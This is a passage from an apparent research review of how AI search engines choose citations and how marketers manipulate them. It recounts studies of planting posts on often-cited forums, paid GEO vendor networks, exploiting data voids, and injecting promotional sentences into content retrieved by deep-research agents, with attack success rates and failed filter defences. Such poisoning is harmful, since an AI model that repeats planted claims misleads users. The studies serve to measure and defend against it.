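| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data (labels in the code for machines) | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (by one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences within websites is statistically significant. As in the example, the difference is between websites: FAQ blocks appeared on 43 per cent of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23 per cent in the least-cited quarter.

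Two features passed all five of the study's robustness tests: how well a page's title matched the questions, and how well its best-matching paragraph did. Pages had 14.1 per cent more citations for each standard deviation of improvement in the title's match, and 15.5 per cent more for each in the paragraph's. The paragraph did not have to be near the top of the page. With ChatGPT alone, the title made no difference, probably because ChatGPT rewrites the question before it searches.

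These results are only associations. For example, a company might put FAQ blocks mainly on its less important pages, and a comparison within its website would then understate their value. Still, Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, found much the same using about two million citations from four engines. When they compared pages of the same site, the benefits of the standard checklist mostly shrank or vanished. The page feature most strongly associated with citation was how well the page matched the questions. Both work for Discovered Labs, which sells GEO services, so their finding that much of the checklist does little contradicts what such companies usually advertise.

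The two studies disagree about how much the website matters. Moore and Dunne found that most of the variation in citations is between websites, whereas Chen and Koudas found that only 13 per cent is between websites and 87 per cent is between pages of the same site. Differences in their samples may explain part of the gap, since Moore and Dunne's main analysis covers brands' own sites in business software, while Chen and Koudas included over a thousand independent sites.

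### Retrieval matters more than page features

Something other than page features must explain why the engines cite some of a company's pages often and others rarely. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because citation counts from odd and even days were closely correlated (0.82). To find the cause, Chen and Koudas resent the 651 questions to the engines 13 times by 7 October. ChatGPT's API returns the sub-queries and the ranked list of pages that each search finds, so they could see which retrieved pages the model had not cited.

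ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 pages it cited had appeared in its search results. It cited 43.8 per cent of the pages that its search ranked first, 12.2 per cent of those at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5 per cent of those at ranks 11 to 20. FAQ blocks did not help at this stage either, as pages with them were slightly less likely to be cited than others at the same rank.

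Some of the advantage of a high rank comes from where a page sits in the model's input. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas showed the models eight real sources for each question and rotated their order. ChatGPT's model cited the first source in 60 per cent of answers and the last in 43 per cent. The order made no difference for Gemini's model.

The researchers then counted how often the repeated searches retrieved each page and how often it reached the top five. These counts explained 32 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website, while all the page features together explained 2.8 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the retrieval counts among each website's pages as a check, the share they explained fell to almost nothing.

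Retrieval comes just before citation, so it almost inevitably predicts citation well. A page's content also affects whether a search finds it, so the comparison doesn't mean that retrieval matters eleven times as much as writing. In the comparison, the features consultants can count, such as headings, lists and FAQ blocks, did little to predict which pages the search would find. ChatGPT's search seems to rank pages more by meaning than by shared words, but meaning accounts for only a small part of the order. The other signals remain unknown.

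A publisher cannot simply write for the sub-queries, because they keep changing. ChatGPT turned each question into about four sub-queries, kept 43 per cent of the user's words, and added a brand the user had not named to 28 per cent of the sub-queries. When Chen and Koudas repeated a question on the same day, only 2.7 per cent of the distinct sub-queries appeared in both runs. Of the distinct pages cited, 15 per cent appeared in both, so different sub-queries often led to the same pages.

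The consumer version of ChatGPT is harder to check. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) examined 180 of its responses and found only 5 of the 604 cited pages among the search results the interface exposed. They suspect that those results are a separate list for display, not the pool from which the model chose its citations. The finding that ChatGPT cites only pages it has retrieved therefore rests on data from the API.

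### How far a Google ranking helps

Paying for ordinary SEO does not work well as a way to get cited by ChatGPT, because most of the pages ChatGPT retrieves do not rank highly on Google. Chen and Koudas looked up ChatGPT's sub-queries on Google within a day or two and found that 97 per cent of the pages it had retrieved were absent from Google's top 50, though about half of the pages belonged to websites that did appear there. Gemini's API uses Google Search, yet 93 per cent of the pages it cited were also missing from the top 50.

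Google's AI Overviews are much closer to its ordinary search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that, for medical questions, overviews cited 44.4 per cent of the top five results. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found an overlap of just under half between overview links and the top ten results, and almost none for a GPT model that could choose when to search. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports a vendor's count across 15,000 prompts, in which 28.6 per cent of the pages Perplexity cited ranked in Google's top ten, against about 8 per cent for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

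Google's advice that ordinary SEO still applies is therefore reasonable for AI Overviews but a poor guide to ChatGPT. Puerto and colleagues' case for SEO over rewriting is limited in the same way, because ranking high on Google does not secure a high place in ChatGPT's own list.

### Model memory and brand names

An engine can name a brand from memory, without retrieving any page about it. Chen and Koudas measured this memory by asking models, with search switched off, which brands and websites they would recommend. When ChatGPT's model associated a brand with a question, it included the brand in its searches 67 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent otherwise. At equal rank, websites in the model's memory had 1.6 times the odds of being cited.

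Among ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the user had not named, 46 per cent had no cited page that named the brand. These mentions may not all have come from memory. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) found that when the larger GPT-5.5 searched the web, 95.5 per cent of its brand mentions appeared in at least one of the sources it returned. That study counts only answers for which the engine searched, and GPT-5.5 returned more sources per answer. Nearly a third of ChatGPT's answers in the home-internet collection cited nothing, which probably explains part of the difference. The presence of a brand's name on a returned page also does not prove that the model took it from there.

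Experiments with swapped names give firmer evidence. Chen and Koudas described five products in profiles of equal length, with and without the brand names, and asked the models for a top three. When the profiles included names, ChatGPT's model put the cable company Spectrum in its top three 33 percentage points less often for questions about fibre internet, and Google Fiber 12 points more often. In another version, the prompt stated that the names were random and carried no information, but the same profile still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80 per cent of answers under one name and 39 per cent under another. Because the researchers controlled the names, the experiments show that the names caused these differences, though only for small models reading constructed inputs.

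Monaco and colleagues ran a similar test on real product pages with four models, including GPT-5.5. In a set of five pages, a page ranked 3.21 on average under its true brand and product name and 3.65 under invented ones. The true names thus raised the page by 0.44 places, while rewriting it without changing its facts raised it by 0.02. Even lesser-known real brands ranked above invented ones. But when the researchers put other real brands on the page, famous names did no better than obscure ones, so the advantage came from the model recognising the name.

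How much a brand name matters depends on what else the model can compare. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) had three models choose among ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. In head-to-head comparisons, however, an estimated rating advantage of only 0.075 stars was enough for an invented brand to win about half the time. A little-known travel-bag maker may therefore always lose when specifications are equal but still win when its bag is measurably lighter, provided the model sees the weight.

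### Known and unknown brands

Without searching, ChatGPT's model named the proposal software vendors for only 2 to 16 per cent of questions, so it had to get their names from searches. When an answer cited an independent page that named a vendor, the odds that the answer also named that vendor were almost 40 times as high as when it cited no such page. For the large internet providers, which the model could already name without searching, the odds were about four times as high.

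Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, found that AI search engines mentioned well-known brands far more often than small ones. He analysed 102,025 responses from five engines about 102 brands, collected between March and May 2026 by Ranqo, a company he co-founded that sells this kind of tracking. When a question named no brand, household names such as Nike appeared in 73 per cent of answers, established mid-sized brands in 44 per cent, and small brands in 11 per cent. Some gap was to be expected, because Kumar sorted the brands partly by their Wikipedia articles, press coverage and funding, and the engines read much of the same material. The figures measure the size of the gap but do not explain it.

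Web search does not seem to close this gap. Monaco and colleagues asked 80 questions about shopping, travel and insurance in Italy with search on and off. With search on or off, a brand that people looked up ten times as often on Google appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred. Brands in the most popular fifth received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand. However, *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found very limited evidence of a bias towards popular brands. Six models often left out large, established brands, and for cordless drills and hiking jackets they tended to favour premium brands over mass-market ones.

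In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared repeated runs of the same question and found that GPT mentioned a brand 40 percentage points more often, on average, when it also cited the brand's website. Tannenbaum, whose company Aiso sells visibility services, does not claim that the citations caused the mentions. The citation may instead result from the recommendation, if the model searches for the websites of brands it was already going to recommend.

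Editing a product page, then, does little to make a well-known company more visible, because the model has already learned associations with the brand. Those associations can also hurt a company, as they did Spectrum. An unknown company has more to gain from a page that the engine's search can find, whether its own or someone else's. Chen and Koudas suggest that a company could both get accurate associations into the model's memory and make pages available for the searches that follow, but nobody has tested this.

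### What kinds of sources engines cite

Audits disagree on how often AI search engines cite each type of website, partly because they classify websites differently. In Chen and Koudas's home-internet data, companies' own sites received 64 per cent of ChatGPT's citations but only 17 per cent of Gemini's. Moore and Dunne also found that ChatGPT cited brands' sites about three times as often as Gemini did. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), an earlier study from Chen and Koudas's group, found by contrast that 74 per cent of AI citations for software went to independent reviewers and publishers. In Kumar's data, only 2.9 per cent of citations went to the site of the brand he was tracking, while 75 per cent went to other companies, many of them the brand's competitors.

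Ranked "best of" lists made up 21 per cent of the citations Kumar studied, more than any other kind of page. ChatGPT's search also retrieves such lists often, but Chen and Koudas found that the model was less likely to cite them than other pages at the same rank. Lists may be cited often more because searches often find them than because models are more likely to cite them when writing an answer.

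Reference works are cited more often on questions of general knowledge. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found Wikipedia in 49 per cent of the answers from a GPT search model and 28 per cent of Google's AI Overviews. Facebook, Quora and Reddit were also prominent in the overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that overview citations were spread across more sites than Google's ordinary results, with the five most frequent sites accounting for 20 per cent of overview citations and 47 per cent of first-page links. The sites cited in overviews also had higher credibility scores on average, though only about 60 per cent of the citations had a score. *Does the Citation Matter?* found a less favourable pattern for medicine, where overviews cited more commercial health publishers and ordinary results included more government services and academic hospitals.

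A company cannot assume that success on one engine will carry over to another. Tannenbaum's small companion study, *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), found no shared page in 85 per cent of comparisons between two engines answering the same question.

### Unstable citations and the incentive to invest

Even one engine seldom gives the same answer twice. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, tracked four engines in Switzerland and measured the overlap between two answers as the number of sources they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap from one day to the next was between 0.34 and 0.42. Two lists of ten sources that share five would score 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33. Repeating a question within a day gave nearly the same range, so most of the daily change was random variation rather than a change in the engine or the web. Brand mentions were somewhat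 steadier than sources from day to day.

Citations also drift over longer periods. Chen and Koudas divided their 90 days into two-week windows and measured how much of the variation between a website's pages carried over from one window to another. For ChatGPT, it was 40 per cent after two weeks and 14 per cent after ten. For Gemini, it fell from 47 to 29 per cent. Adding up many answers averages out random variation but not drift. A page that did well in July might get few citations in September even if its text has not changed.

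The randomness makes it hard for a publisher to tell whether its spending worked. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, ran 200 questions about running gear and found that Tom's Guide had about 9.5 per cent of the citations and Runner's World 6 per cent. The margins of error overlapped so much that either site could have been ahead. According to *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), rephrasing a shopping question changed the recommended brands more than repeating it did. A vendor that tracks a single question before and after a campaign can easily present a random rise to its client as the campaign's effect.

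Which item an answer names first is even harder to measure. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that two answers to the same question named different items first 32 per cent of the time. Repeating a question eight times almost always identified a clear favourite, but when two items were close, it identified the more frequent one only about half the time. Answers could differ even when they came from the same search and cited the same websites, so a publisher that gains a citation has not necessarily moved its product up the list.

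Small brands, by contrast, often get consistently poor results. Kumar followed each combination of brand, question and engine over at least three runs. The engine never mentioned the brand in 63 per cent of combinations, and the brand appeared in about half the runs in only 7 per cent, so random variation gives small brands few appearances to build on.

Drift also shortens the time in which a page can earn back its cost. Suppose a new page brings the bag maker $100 in extra profit in its first fortnight. If that gain continued every fortnight for a year, the total would be $2,600. If it shrank by a quarter each fortnight, the total would be 100 ÷ 0.25 = $400. ChatGPT's pattern of citations faded at roughly that rate between the second and the tenth week, although that figure describes all pages, not the return on a deliberate improvement.

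At that rate, a $600 article loses money unless it earns at least $150 in its first fortnight, while a generated page that cost 12 cents needs to earn only 3 cents. A publisher with hundreds of cheap pages can also expect some of them to be cited at any given time and can replace the rest, a protection that a careful publisher with one expensive page lacks. For citations alone, drift therefore favours publishers who spend little on each page, as well as companies whose names the models learned in training. It also gives newcomers repeated chances, however, and a laboratory test or an original report may keep its value through other channels.

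## Posting on third-party sites that AI search engines cite

A publisher whose own pages rarely come up in an engine's searches can post on a site that comes up more often. In Kumar's data, the tracked brand's own site received 2.9 per cent of citations, compared with 4.2 per cent for YouTube, 3.8 for technology and business media, 3.3 for Reddit and other forums, and 2.6 for Wikipedia. A small bag maker can upload a video or join a forum whenever it likes, which is not true of appearing in a business magazine. Chen and Koudas found that forum pages had 78 per cent more citations than articles on the same website, although the margin of error was wide (40 to 127 per cent).

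Spammers have used other people's sites for decades. In comment spam, they posted links in comments, and in guest posting, they gave a blog a free article that linked back to their own site. Both depended on the link, so a search engine could remove most of the benefit by ignoring it. A post written for an AI search engine doesn't need a link. The bag maker gains if the engine reads a sentence praising its bag and repeats it, and a "nofollow" tag doesn't prevent this because it applies only to links.

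404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes a closer forerunner, a kind of "parasite SEO". Companies bought Reddit accounts and used AI to recommend products in threads, because a Reddit post could rank highly on Google within minutes. People who clicked on such a thread could at least see who had posted and what others had replied, which an AI answer may not show.

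### How open the cited sites are

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai measured how easily an ordinary person can publish on the sites that AI search engines cite. In March 2026 they asked ten engines 120 questions about products, technical documentation, news and opinions. They class four of the engines (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) as part of the English-language web and the other six, including Doubao, Wenxin and DeepSeek, as part of the Chinese-language web. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites.

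Some engines draw most of their citations from a few sites. Wenxin's top 20 websites supplied 71 per cent of its citations, compared with 20.5 per cent for DeepSeek's top 20. Chinese engines also cited their owners' sites more than other engines did. Baidu owns Wenxin, and Baidu's sites received 24 per cent of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on other engines.

Six to ten of each engine's ten most-cited websites let ordinary users publish. The cited pages on those sites are not necessarily by ordinary users, since broadcasters also post on YouTube. In April the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Fifteen sites had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was one of the harder sites because many of its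 communities require new members to build a record of well-received contributions, and moderators readily delete posts.

### Posts about invented subjects

The researchers then published 27 articles on nine sites about three subjects: an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise in an answer. They questioned all ten engines every day for a week.

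| | Invented concept | Programmers | Invented keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines that cited a post within seven days | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Answers citing a post, once the engine had first done so | 62.9% | 18.8% | 36.4% |
| Answers repeating a planted detail, once the engine had first cited a post | 32.2% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

The table's percentages exclude engines that never cited a post and the days before each of the other engines first cited one. Across all 1,004 answers from the week, 17.5 per cent cited a post and 7.5 per cent repeated a planted detail. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37 per cent of its later answers but never repeated anything distinctive from them, so a citation doesn't guarantee that an answer will repeat a post's claims. The articles were deleted after eleven days, but Doubao was still citing them four days later.

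In a replication with ten more invented subjects, among them a toy, a bookshop and a theme park, a median of five of the ten engines cited a post, compared with eight for the original concept. The number ranged from none to eight, and only a scented storage box received no citations, apparently because the engines misread its name. However, the share of answers that cited a post was higher than before, at 32.4 per cent of 2,100, and 28.8 per cent repeated a planted detail. This may be because the researchers posted only on the three sites that had worked best in the first experiment. Nine of the ten subjects in the replication produced at least one citation, so the summary in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), that other topics mostly failed to land, fits the keyboard and the question about programmers but not the replication.

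Another test shows why a publisher might give up on its own site. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of matching articles about five little-known travel destinations. They posted one article from each pair on a site that AI search engines often cite and the other on a site that the engines rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site showed up first every time. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before it showed up in any engine, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had no effect within a week.

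Posting more articles on an often-cited site brought more citations in total but fewer per article. One article about an invented subject received 24 citations across the ten engines, while 20 articles about another received 128, or about six each. The researchers used a different subject for each number of articles, so the subjects may explain part of the difference.

Because the subjects were invented, an answer could be traced back to a post, but the posts also had no competition. When someone asks about a concept that no other page mentions, the engine can cite only the planted articles or nothing, which is close to what researchers call a data void. A bag maker who wants to appear under "best carry-on bags" has to displace thousands of existing pages. The posts did much worse on the question about programmers, which came nearest to such a case. The experiments also did not test whether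 an engine would recommend the invented keyboard over a real one, or whether anyone would believe the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that posting can reliably control arbitrary answers.

### Paying someone else to post

To see whether companies already sell this service, the researchers paid a Chinese GEO vendor $14, its minimum price for targeting one engine. They supplied a made-up imaging technique and said they wanted more visibility for a recent publication. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated made-up terms that had not appeared in any engine's answers before the purchase.

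The purchase shows that a customer can buy such a result, but not how often customers get one. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with any success rate from about 2.5 to 100 per cent. The purchase also involved just one vendor, one engine that cited a post, and a subject with no competition.

*GEOHunter* examined the trade on a much larger scale. Its researchers, most of them at the University of California, Los Angeles, ordered two articles about a fictitious company, then looked for accounts that behaved like the ones that published them, for example by posting about the same obscure brand on the same day. They identified 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms, analysed 1,985 of them, and classified 466,357 of those accounts' posts as promotional. Only the two articles they ordered are known to be paid, and they inferred the rest from posting patterns.

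In earlier measurements, Chinese search spam mostly promoted gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. In this network, 96 per cent of the posts for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services, from skincare to exam preparation. The accounts often had names like those of news outlets, but the median account on the video platform Bilibili had nine followers, so the posts depend on search engines to find them.

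Many of the posts are ranked lists with the client at the top. For one bicycle maker, 188 accounts published 1,185 posts, most of them rankings. One post named the brand as king in a supposedly traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens". When the researchers asked for a ranking of road bikes, Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

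Network accounts had written 4.5 per cent of the pages that nine engines cited for questions in the clients' product categories. Counting every cited page that names a client raises the share to 20 per cent, but that includes genuine coverage. In a larger set of questions, answers named the client 52 per cent of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68 per cent of the time. One can't say how much of the 52 per cent was due to the posts without knowing how often the engines would have named these clients anyway. Clients that posted more were not named more often. That differs from the Fudan result, probably because real brands, unlike an invented subject, have other pages written about them.

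Although the network promoted a stock-advisory client, the engines mentioned the client's regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers about its reliability. When asked to recommend GEO vendors, however, they named at least one that advertised through the network in 21 of 25 answers.

### A few pages behind many questions

A planted post is worth more if engines find it for many questions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, examined how often deep-research agents do this. These are AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. The researchers, from Cornell Tech, gave three openly available agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or finding brunch in Detroit.

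User-generated content, which ordinary account holders post on someone else's site, made up 17 to 23 per cent of the pages the agents retrieved. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that it retrieved for two or more questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. Some repetition was to be expected because most questions within a topic were rewordings of one another, but the agents write their own sub-queries, which could have led to different pages each time.

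Zhang and colleagues then tested what would happen if someone added a sentence to the user-written page that came up most often for each topic. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added about 13 words promoting an invented business to the short excerpt of that page, so they did not post anything online. In one case the sentence praised a nonexistent restaurant in a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. The resulting report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

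For the agent to mention the business, it first had to receive the altered text (exposure, E) and then use it (mention, M). The probability of a mention is therefore

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M given E]

With the agent Co-STORM, the altered page came up in about 61 per cent of runs, and about half of the reports from those runs mentioned the business, so about 31 per cent of all reports did (0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307).

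| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the altered text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report mentioned the business, if the agent received the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report mentioned the business, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract presents the range of 38 to 51 per cent as a share of the generated reports, but that range applies only to runs in which the agent received the altered text. Among all reports, the range is 22 to 37 per cent.

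A real comment would do worse because it would have to get past the site's moderators, enter the search engine's index, and appear in the excerpt the agent receives, all of which the simulation skipped. If, for illustration, one comment in five did all three, Co-STORM's rate would fall from 31 to 6 per cent. The researchers also gave the agents whole Reddit threads with a longer addition at the end, and altered three pages per topic instead of one. The added text then made up at most 4 per cent of what the agents read, but 30 to 53 per cent of the reports by agents that received it mentioned the business.

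Results varied widely by topic. The agents often mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company after receiving the text, but mentioned an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent of reports. Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models are more sceptical about unknown investments. A later test used 460 questions adapted from real forum posts about dietary supplements and similar substances. Co-STORM received the altered text for 21.5 per cent of the questions and mentioned the nonexistent substance in 10 per cent of its reports. When it received the text, it mentioned the substance 46.5 per cent of the time, about the same as in the earlier test. Fewer questions led to an altered page because they were more varied than the earlier rewordings of a single question.

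GPT-4o mini, an old and small model by the standards of late 2026, wrote all the reports. The researchers could not run the test on the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google without publishing false claims on the live web, which they considered unethical.

### Whether filters can catch planted text

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content altogether. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, the simulated attack could no longer reach Co-STORM. The agent did not search for replacements, so the average number of pages behind a report fell from 12.5 to 10.2. They conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale of one to five. A language model gave these scores, mostly for how well the report was written, so they may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience,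 which is what people usually want from a forum. Blocking might therefore harm a report on whether a suitcase's wheels last much more than one on tax law.

Filtering individual passages did not work. Older attacks on retrieval systems often produced garbled text, which a program can spot by measuring how predictable the words are. The planted sentences were more fluent than genuine forum posts, so such a filter would tend to delete the genuine ones. Checking the finished report did not work either. Two clean reports on related questions differed more from each other than a manipulated report differed from the clean report on the same question. Having a language model screen every user-written excerpt would add 7 to 11 per cent to the number of model calls, but the researchers did not test how many planted sentences this would catch.

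*GEOHunter* recommends looking at accounts instead of sentences. A post praising a bicycle looks like an opinion on its own, but not when 188 accounts praise the same bicycle with similar titles. An engine could then count copies of one article as one source. This would help against a large network but not against a single comment from an established account.

### Self-promotional ranking pages

A company can also imitate an independent reviewer on its own site by publishing a self-promotional ranking page, a "best of" list that puts its own product at or near the top. The security company SentinelOne, for example, has ranked itself above its competitors in a list on its blog. Such pages resemble the affiliate reviews of the 2010s, except that the publisher is promoting its own product rather than earning a commission on someone else's.

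Lists were the most-cited kind of page in Kumar's data, and they are useful for AI search engines to retrieve because a list compares several products on one page. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, examined 26,283 source pages and found that recently updated "best" lists, including those that companies had written about themselves, were the most prominent type of page in ChatGPT's sources.

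Estimates of how many lists are self-promotional differ by a factor of three or four, even within the software industry. Wells (2026), in *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, tracked 232,000 citations of 13,000 lists between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that about 11 per cent went to lists in which a company recommended its own product. The share was 3.6 per cent for ChatGPT and about 10 per cent for Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. In Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, based on 18,084 questions, 34 to 47 per cent of cited lists were self-promotional, depending on the platform. The company came first in 87 per cent of the self-promotional lists, and only 16 per cent clearly disclosed that it was the publisher.

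The gap may exist partly because Wells included only the 1,000 lists that engines retrieved most each week, and large review sites probably publish many of those. The proportion also depends heavily on the product, ranging from 12 to 76 per cent across software categories in Minuttia and Convex Works' data. All these figures come from companies that work in marketing or sell marketing tools, and none of them is strong evidence about suitcases.

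Wells found no sign that engines were filtering out such lists over the twelve weeks. Seer Interactive's *The listicle window is closing in AI search* reports that ChatGPT cited 30 per cent fewer lists in January 2026 than in December 2025. Both findings can be true, since an engine may cite fewer lists while the share that are self-promotional stays the same.

Companies seem to gain less from these pages than the citations suggest. Rijo (2026), in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*, reports data from a GEO vendor showing that AI answers mentioned a brand 39 per cent of the time when they cited its own list, compared with 19 per cent otherwise. But the share that recommended the brand rose only from 4 to 7 per cent, and part of that rise may be because the engines already favoured some of the brands.

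The lists can also help competitors. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Lily Ray (lilyraynyc) found that Google's AI features may cite a company's list and recommend the rivals on it but not the company itself. Makosiewicz (2026) reached a similar conclusion after a four-month experiment, described in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)*.

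The number of mentions may explain this. Suppose ten small bag makers each publish a list that ranks their own bag first and Samsonite second, and none mentions the other nine. An engine that reads all ten lists finds Samsonite ten times and each small maker once. If it ignores what companies write about themselves, only the Samsonite mentions remain.

### Reddit and its moderators

Reddit has become the main English-language target because it is known as a source for AI answers. In October 2025, Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* described companies becoming active there for this reason. Some of this activity is open, such as answering questions under the company's name or buying Reddit's advertisements. Covert posting has also become a business. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, GEO firms use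 bots, false identities and people paid to praise brands. One firm, RedRover, advertises "an army of agents" that publishes blog articles and Reddit posts at scale.

How much these companies get for their money depends on the engine. In the Fudan study, Reddit was the most-cited website for both Grok and Google's AI search. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that user-generated content made up only 26 per cent of the overviews' citations for shopping searches, compared with 54 per cent of the links on Google's ordinary first page. A company that posts on Reddit may therefore still get more from traditional search.

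OpenAI's systems seem to cite user-written pages even less. Over the 176 questions in the Cornell Tech study, such pages received 3 of the 748 citations by OpenAI's deep-research agent and 623 of the 5,157 by Google's. This is consistent with the idea that ChatGPT often consults Reddit threads but seldom cites them, and ChatGPT does leave most of the pages it retrieves uncited. But Zhang and colleagues could see only the commercial agents' citations, so OpenAI's agent may not have retrieved the threads at all. The difference matters to anyone who pays for posts, because a thread that the model reads without citing can still lead it to mention a brand.

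Volunteer moderators have to deal with the posts that companies write for AI search engines to cite. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental treatments, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that "companies are using us for AEO" (answer engine optimisation) and that the volume of posts was hurting the quality of discussion. The ban also stopped honest members from asking about two of the community's most popular subjects.

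404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a thread that a moderator considered planted. The poster shared screenshots from a health app and asked for advice about high cholesterol. After other members had replied, the poster added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. Until then, the thread had looked much like a genuine request for help. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, and eventually deleted the thread.

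Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell Tech researchers, told 404 Media that moderators cannot forbid people to name a good restaurant because the comment might mislead a language model. His colleague Hal Triedman said that the companies behind AI search engines in effect rely on moderators and Wikipedia editors to judge sources, while putting them under growing strain. Reddit replied that it has detected fake accounts for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human is behind them. That check would catch some bots, but not people whom companies pay to post.

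## Questions on which few other pages exist

The concept invented for the Fudan experiment had a great advantage because no other page mentioned it. Many real questions also have few pages about them. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018 for searches that return few or no results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) also applies the term to searches for which the existing pages are deeply problematic. One of its examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. The first page of results for the name consisted mostly of pages that weather and directory services generate for every town in the country, so anyone with a website and a little SEO could have appeared there too.

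SEO practitioners knew about such gaps long before they had a name. In 2004 a company held a contest to reach first place on Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had appeared nowhere on the web. According to Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), the blogger Anil Dash beat the specialists with a single post because his blog was already well known and many readers linked to it, and the post still ranked first fifteen years later.

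In a revised version of their report, Golebiewski and boyd (2019) distinguish five types of data void:

| Type | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for a name before reliable reports exist | After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, early posts falsely blamed the left-wing Antifa movement |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin a phrase, publish pages about it and then spread it | "Crisis actors", from the false claim that people affected by school shootings are performers |
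| Outdated terms | Most writers drop a term that people still search for | Hostile writers came to supply much of the newer material on "social justice" |
| Fragmented concepts | Two wordings of one question lead to separate sets of pages | In 2018, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" brought up different results |
| Problematic queries | Reliable sources rarely address the question as worded | "Did the Holocaust happen?" brought up pages by Holocaust deniers |

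Companies create data voids too, usually without bad intent. When a bag maker launches a product under a new name, only its own pages mention that name for a while. But it could also invent an impressive-sounding waterproofing standard, print it on the label, and publish the only page that explains it. Anyone who asks an AI search engine about the standard would then get the bag maker's account.

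### How an AI answer hides thin sourcing

A shopper who looks up the invented standard in an ordinary search engine sees one link to the bag maker, followed by unrelated links. An AI search engine may turn the bag maker's page into three confident sentences with a citation, which look much like a summary of thirty independent tests. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that data voids are therefore potentially more dangerous in AI search than in ordinary search.

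Results pages also had weaknesses. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the Antifa claim to far-right media, but search engines cut the headline off before the attribution. As boyd recalls in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), search engines at the time never displayed a notice that there was too little information, because their designers wanted them to return something. An AI answer could in principle warn readers better than a list of links, because it can include a sentence saying that only one source was found.

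### The Abu Dhabi experiment

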